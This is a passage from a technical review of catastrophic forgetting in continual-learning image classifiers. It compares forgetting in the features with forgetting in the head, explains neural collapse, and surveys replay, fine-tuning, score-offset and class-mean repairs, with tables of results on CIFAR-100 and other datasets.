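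For each network, the researchers stored a fixed percentage of every task's images and drew each training batch equally from all the tasks so far. On CIFAR-100, 1 percent is five images per class. After the last task, they compared output forgetting with feature forgetting, using linear probes trained on the full dataset. In single-head networks, one probe had to separate the classes from all the tasks.

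A small buffer kept feature forgetting low, but output forgetting fell slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old images. The gap was wide in single-head networks and much narrower in multi-head ones. In the pretrained networks, feature forgetting was almost zero at any buffer size, so nearly all the forgetting was in the head. Three other replay methods produced the same gap on CIFAR-100.

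Lanzillotta and colleagues plot these results as curves and give numbers for only one variant, a ResNet trained on four 25-class tasks with 5 percent of the old images stored. Its features pass through a layer with ten outputs before the head. Forgetting is in percentage points.

| Setting | Output forgetting | Feature forgetting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
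| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

Here, storing 25 images per class did not protect the features. The narrow layer probably made the forgetting worse, but whether a small buffer prevents feature forgetting clearly depends on the network. Part of the drop in class-incremental accuracy isn't forgetting, because the network chooses among 25 classes after the first task and 100 after the last.

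### Neural collapse

The researchers explain the gap with neural collapse, a state that networks approach when training continues after they fit every training image. In its complete form, all the training images of a class have the same features, which can be treated as a single point. The points for different classes lie at equal distances from their common centre and as far from one another as possible, and the head's weights for each class line up with the direction of its point from the centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class directions is $-1/(K-1)$, so the directions are 120 degrees apart for three classes and just over 90 degrees apart for 100.

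Lanzillotta and colleagues tracked these properties as networks learned CIFAR-100 with 5 percent replay. Collapse appeared in every task, but only for the images used in training, which were the current task's images and the stored ones. In domain-incremental learning, the arrangement kept its shape because the number of classes stayed the same. In class-incremental learning, each new task added points and the network had to rebuild the arrangement.

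In multi-head networks, each task's classes formed their own arrangement, with no consistent relation between tasks, because the loss doesn't compare classes from different tasks. The gap is probably narrow in these networks because a head that chooses only among its own task's classes can't assign an old image to a class from a newer task.

In class-incremental training without replay, the old classes never appear as correct answers. Earlier theory predicts that their head weights then converge to the same values, so the head can no longer tell the old classes apart. Drawing each batch equally from all tasks prevents this even when the buffer is small, though it can't make the stored images representative.

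### A boundary that a few images cannot settle

Suppose a backbone has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all stored cat images have collapsed to (1, 0) and all stored dog images to (−1, 0). The head computes $x_1+a\,x_2$ and predicts "cat" if the result is positive. Because $x_2$ is zero for every stored image, the head classifies them all correctly for any value of $a$, and the loss on them doesn't depend on $a$.

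The features of images that the network did not store have not collapsed. Suppose one of these cats has the features (−0.1, 0.5) and one of the dogs has (0.1, −0.5). The head classifies both correctly with $a=1$ and both incorrectly with $a=0$. A probe trained on all the old images would learn to separate the classes using the second feature, but the stored images contain no information about that feature.

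Neural collapse does favour one of these solutions, because it aligns the head's weights with the class points. In the example, that solution is $a=0$, where the head has zero weight along every direction in which the stored images don't vary.

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured two errors in estimating a class's features from its stored images. The stored images understate the spread of the class, since 25 images can vary in at most 24 directions while the final features of an 18-layer ResNet have 512 dimensions. Their average also lies too far from the common centre. To see how much each error matters, they built classifiers on the Tiny ImageNet features that assign an image to the nearest class mean after correcting for the spread. Accuracy fell when they took the means from the buffer, and also when they ignored the spread. When they took both the means and the spread from the buffer,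 the classifier did worse than the network's own head.

The error in an estimated mean shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images. This rule is optimistic because it assumes a random sample, and training pulls the features of the stored images away from those of the rest of the class. The gap closes about as slowly as one would expect.

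Which images the network stores also matters. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* found that the network tends to forget a class more when the final-layer gradients of the class's stored images differ more from those of all the class's original images. In *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026), 100 carefully chosen CIFAR-100 images gave a final accuracy of 33.4 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for 100 random images and 31.9 percent for 300. Better selection may improve the features as well as the final classifier, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

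### Old classes that behave like unseen ones

In a collapsed network, the differences between the current class points span a small subspace, $S$, and the head uses only the part of the features that lies in $S$. Lanzillotta and colleagues projected the mean features of each CIFAR-100 class onto $S$ while a network trained without replay. Shortly after each change of task, the projections of the old classes fell to nearly zero, like those of classes the network had never seen. On average, the head then gives the current classes nearly equal scores for images of an old class.

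This fits the erasure Ramasesh and colleagues found, in which old images come to vary mostly along the new task's directions. Individual old images can spread widely within $S$ even when their class averages coincide there.

Whatever still separates the averages of the old classes lies outside $S$. According to the theory, the loss no longer changes those features late in training, and only weight decay does. Weight decay is the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the fraction of the old signal left after $t$ steps is

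$$v=(1-\eta\lambda)^{t}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, decay shrinks a weight by 0.005 percent per step, leaving about 37 percent of it after 20,000 steps. The main ResNet runs used a weight decay of 0.0001, which leaves 82 percent. In those runs a CIFAR-100 task took about 15,600 steps, so 20,000 steps is somewhat more than one task.

How well a probe can use the signal also depends on the noise within $S$, which grows with the size of the current class means, $\beta$. Leaving out constants, the ratio of signal to noise is

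$$\frac{1}{\beta/v^{2}+1}.$$

With $\beta=1$, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when 37 percent of the signal is left. Weight decay therefore erases the old signal but also protects it by keeping $\beta$ small.

$\beta$ grew from task to task, apparently because the weights for new classes start out smaller than the trained ones. When the researchers started the new weights at a matching size, $\beta$ stopped growing, but forgetting and accuracy barely changed. This casts doubt on how much $\beta$ matters.

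The theorems assume complete neural collapse, small steps and a head whose weights span exactly $S$. The proof also has gaps. It shows that gradient updates never move the weights in a direction that would change only the features outside $S$, but an update that changes features inside $S$ can also change those outside it. The proof also covers only training images, so it doesn't apply to the old images, which are missing from training.

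The 37 percent figure is best read as an illustration, because the decay rate is also uncertain. The proof treats features as proportional to the weights, but in a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking every weight by 1 percent shrinks the features by almost 10 percent, so the signal would vanish much faster. Batch normalization has the opposite effect, because it cancels any change in the scale of the filters just before it.

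For replay, the researchers assume that a fraction $\pi$ of an old class's features behaves like collapsed training data and the rest like data from an unseen class. The signal-to-noise ratio then settles at a level proportional to $\pi^2/(1-\pi)^2$, so any buffer preserves some separability indefinitely, provided that even the smallest buffer makes $\pi$ positive. This guarantee can be very weak, since the expression is 1 when $\pi$ is 0.5 but only 0.012 when $\pi$ is 0.1.

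### Fine-tuning the most sensitive weights

If the head causes most of the forgetting, briefly retraining it on the stored images should recover some accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested this with forgetting-prioritized fine-tuning. After ordinary training, their method retrains only the groups of weights that change more than average between tasks, mainly the head and the batch normalization weights, on the stored images for 300 steps. These groups make up 0.15 percent of the weights in an 18-layer ResNet, 0.32 percent in an 11-layer VGG and 1.13 percent in a small fully connected network.

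The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, split into five two-class tasks with one head, 500 stored images and five epochs per task. A-GEM uses stored images only to adjust gradients that would harm old tasks. DER, in this study, stores the network's scores with each image and trains the network to reproduce them, and DER++ also trains on the image's label. iCaRL classifies an image by comparing its features with the average features of each class's stored images.

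| Method | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 19.5 | 57.8 |
| Basic replay | 57.6 | 65.5 |
| DER | 56.0 | 67.5 |
| iCaRL | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| DER++ | 67.1 | 69.1 |

A-GEM's 19.5 percent is about what a network would score if it remembered only the last of the five tasks. Changing 0.15 percent of its weights almost tripled the score, so its features must still have separated many of the old classes. DER++ gained least, presumably because it had already used the stored images well. A network trained on all the tasks together scored 81.1 percent, far more than any of the repaired networks. On Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning raised basic replay from 10.1 to 18.6 percent, compared with 41.6 for joint training.

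Zhao and colleagues also dropped replay and paused ordinary training at intervals to fine-tune for 100 steps. This periodic version has to change many more weights, up to 24.9 percent of the ResNet, so the 1.13 percent ceiling applies only to the version that fine-tunes once at the end. On CIFAR-10, the periodic version reached 64.4 percent accuracy, or 66.4 percent when it also used stored scores. In a comparison with longer training, the version with stored scores reached 74.3 percent, against 70.5 for DER and 72.7 for DER++. It needed 55 percent as much arithmetic as DER and 37 percent as much as DER++.

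The best weights to fine-tune differed between the two versions. On a set of tissue images, fine-tuning once at the end worked best with only the head and batch normalization, which together hold 0.127 percent of the weights. The periodic version also needed the ResNet's third stage, and did worse when it included the last stage. Leaving out the head badly hurt the periodic version in class-incremental learning, but made little difference when the images changed from sketches to photographs and the classes stayed the same.

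Fine-tuning the whole network at the end works about as well as fine-tuning only selected weights. In 13 comparisons on two datasets, the selected weights gave higher accuracy in seven, and no difference exceeded 1.7 points. The main benefit of selecting weights is therefore less computation, since it cut the arithmetic of fine-tuning by 15 to 67 percent. The selected weights are enough for a repair, but they may not be the ones that caused the forgetting.

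### Shifting the scores

An even simpler repair adds the same number to the scores of all the last task's classes. Suppose an old cat image scores 2.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "truck", a class from the last task. Adding −1 to the last task's scores lowers "truck" to 1.5, so "cat" becomes the highest score. This wouldn't help if "dog", a class from an earlier task, scored 2.2, because the repair doesn't change the scores of earlier classes. The repair therefore separates errors caused by a general preference for new classes, which it can correct, from confusion among earlier classes, which it can't.

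Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, used this offset in the best-controlled test of bias in the head. They trained an 18-layer ResNet with DER++ on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, using 500 stored images and eight random seeds. They set each network's offset so that, on 500 images withheld from training, the average probability given to the last task matched its share of the classes.

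DER++ stores scores for all 100 classes with each image, including classes the network had not yet learned. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues stopped matching the scores of the classes learned later. In another, they kept matching but swapped the stored scores among the incorrect classes that the network had already learned. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Change to training | Loss before the offset | Loss after the offset |
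|---|---|---|
| No matching for classes learned later | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Scores swapped among known classes | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The larger loss came almost entirely from a bias toward the last task. Matching the stored scores had mainly kept the scores of new classes low on old images, and a fixed target of −2 worked as well as the stored values. The smaller loss remained because swapping the scores made the network worse at telling similar classes apart. When the network had to choose only among the classes of the correct task, the swap lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

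The same offset changes how some published methods compare. ER-ACE, which alters how the loss treats new and stored images, beat basic replay by 12.8 points before the offset and by 0.3 after it. DER and DER++ still led basic replay by 4.8 and 5.7 points after the offset. In this setting, a single number, the offset, could therefore replace nearly all of ER-ACE's advantage. We can't tell from the offset whether the remaining errors come from the features or the rest of the head.

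Correcting the bias on the stored images can backfire. *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route* (Larue, 2026) studied networks whose head is fixed in the arrangement that neural collapse produces. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-100, they classified 85.5 percent of test images correctly when given each image's task and 41.7 percent when not. In the second case, nearly all the errors came from choosing a class in the wrong task. The networks chose a class from the correct task for only 42.8 percent of test images, and 97 percent of those answers were right.

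The problem did not show up on the stored images, because the same networks assigned almost all of them to the correct task. When Larue fitted a bias correction for each task on the stored images, accuracy fell to 29.9 percent. Deng and colleagues' offset probably worked because they chose it on images the network had not trained on. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) describes an older method that similarly sets aside a small part of the training data to fit its correction. Zhao and colleagues did repair networks with the stored images, but they trained for only five epochs per task in their main experiments, which may have left those images less collapsed.

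Larue's own repair leaves the backbone unchanged and adds a second score to the head's. This score measures how close an image is to the centre of each class, relative to the spread of that class's stored images. Because the centres of old classes move as the backbone trains, Larue estimates their new positions with a linear map from the old features to the new ones, fitted on the available training images. Adding the second score without this map had no effect.

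With it, accuracy rose from 41.7 to 49.7 percent, averaged over three seeds, and forgetting fell from 38.6 to 16.3 points. This closed less than a fifth of the gap to the 85.5 percent that the networks reached when given each image's task. Some of the remaining gap may exist because no linear head could separate all 100 classes using the networks' features.

### Replacing the head

Some methods avoid the biased linear head by assigning each image to the class whose mean feature vector is nearest. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) found that this classifier beat the linear head on features trained with replay, even with few stored images. The classifier also removed much of the stability gap, the temporary drop in accuracy that follows each change of task.

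The gains can be very large when the backbone is pretrained. *STABLE* (2026) compares the two kinds of head on three methods that adapt a pretrained network by training small components added to it. The table gives final accuracy in percent over three seeds. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Sequence | Method | Linear head | Class-mean head |
|---|---|---|---|
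| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | L2P | 34.4 | 68.6 |
| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | DualPrompt | 27.4 | 70.4 |
| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | InfLoRA | 38.9 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | L2P | 63.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | DualPrompt | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | InfLoRA | 58.1 | 84.9 |

Other methods keep the linear head but limit how far images of new classes push down the old classes' scores. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes a common fix, computing the loss only over the classes in the current batch. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) instead froze the head weights of absent classes, and found that this removed much of the bias towards recent classes.

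Another approach stores a summary of each class's features instead of images. *GLAM* (2025) records each feature's mean and variance when the network learns the class. Later it freezes the backbone, draws 128 artificial feature vectors per class from normal distributions with those means and variances, and retrains the head on them for five epochs. *LCA* (2026) works similarly but also stores how the features vary together.

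The summaries are computed from all of a class's images, so they don't understate the spread of its features as a small buffer does. With 512 features, a class's means and variances take about 4 kilobytes, little more than one CIFAR image. Storing how every pair of features varies together takes about 525 kilobytes, the space of some 170 images. In both approaches, the summaries go out of date when the backbone changes.

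If the backbone never changes, the head needs no gradient descent at all. Ridge regression, which fits the weights by least squares with a penalty on their size, has an exact solution. *SPARCL* (2026) writes it as

$$W_t=(R_t+\lambda I)^{-1}C_t,$$

where $R_t$ adds up the products of every pair of features over all the images so far, $C_t$ adds up the products of features and labels, and $\lambda$ here sets the size penalty. A new task only adds to the two totals. *AnaCP* (2025) describes how methods of this kind update the head without revisiting old data.

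The result is the same as from fitting all the tasks together, so the order of the tasks doesn't matter. *SPARCL* points out that the weights of old classes can still shift, because all the classes share $R_t$. A joint fit would shift them in the same way, so the shift alone is not a sign of forgetting.

### When a new head is not enough

Repairing the head is most likely to be enough when the backbone is pretrained and the new images resemble its training images. The large gains in *STABLE* fit the finding by Lanzillotta and colleagues that pretrained features show little forgetting. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that realigning only a language model's output layer undid much, but not all, of its apparent forgetting.

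Networks trained from scratch lose more in their features. In the ten-output variant, fitting a new head to all the old data would still have left 26 points of forgetting in class-incremental learning. In domain-incremental learning, where the old and new tasks use the same classes, it would have left 35 of 46 points. The results of Hess and colleagues suggest that, without replay, a repaired head could use little beyond what the network had learned from other tasks.

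A probe trained on all the old data gives a practical estimate of how much accuracy a new linear head could recover. Any remaining gap to joint training comes from features that the network lost or never learned. Zhao and colleagues' repaired replay network scored 65.5 percent on CIFAR-10, against 81.1 percent for joint training. Without a probe, it is unclear how much of that 15.6-point gap comes from the head and how much from the features. More stored images or better summaries of the old classes would be worthwhile if the probe scored near 81 percent, but if it scored near 65, only a change in how the backbone trains could help.
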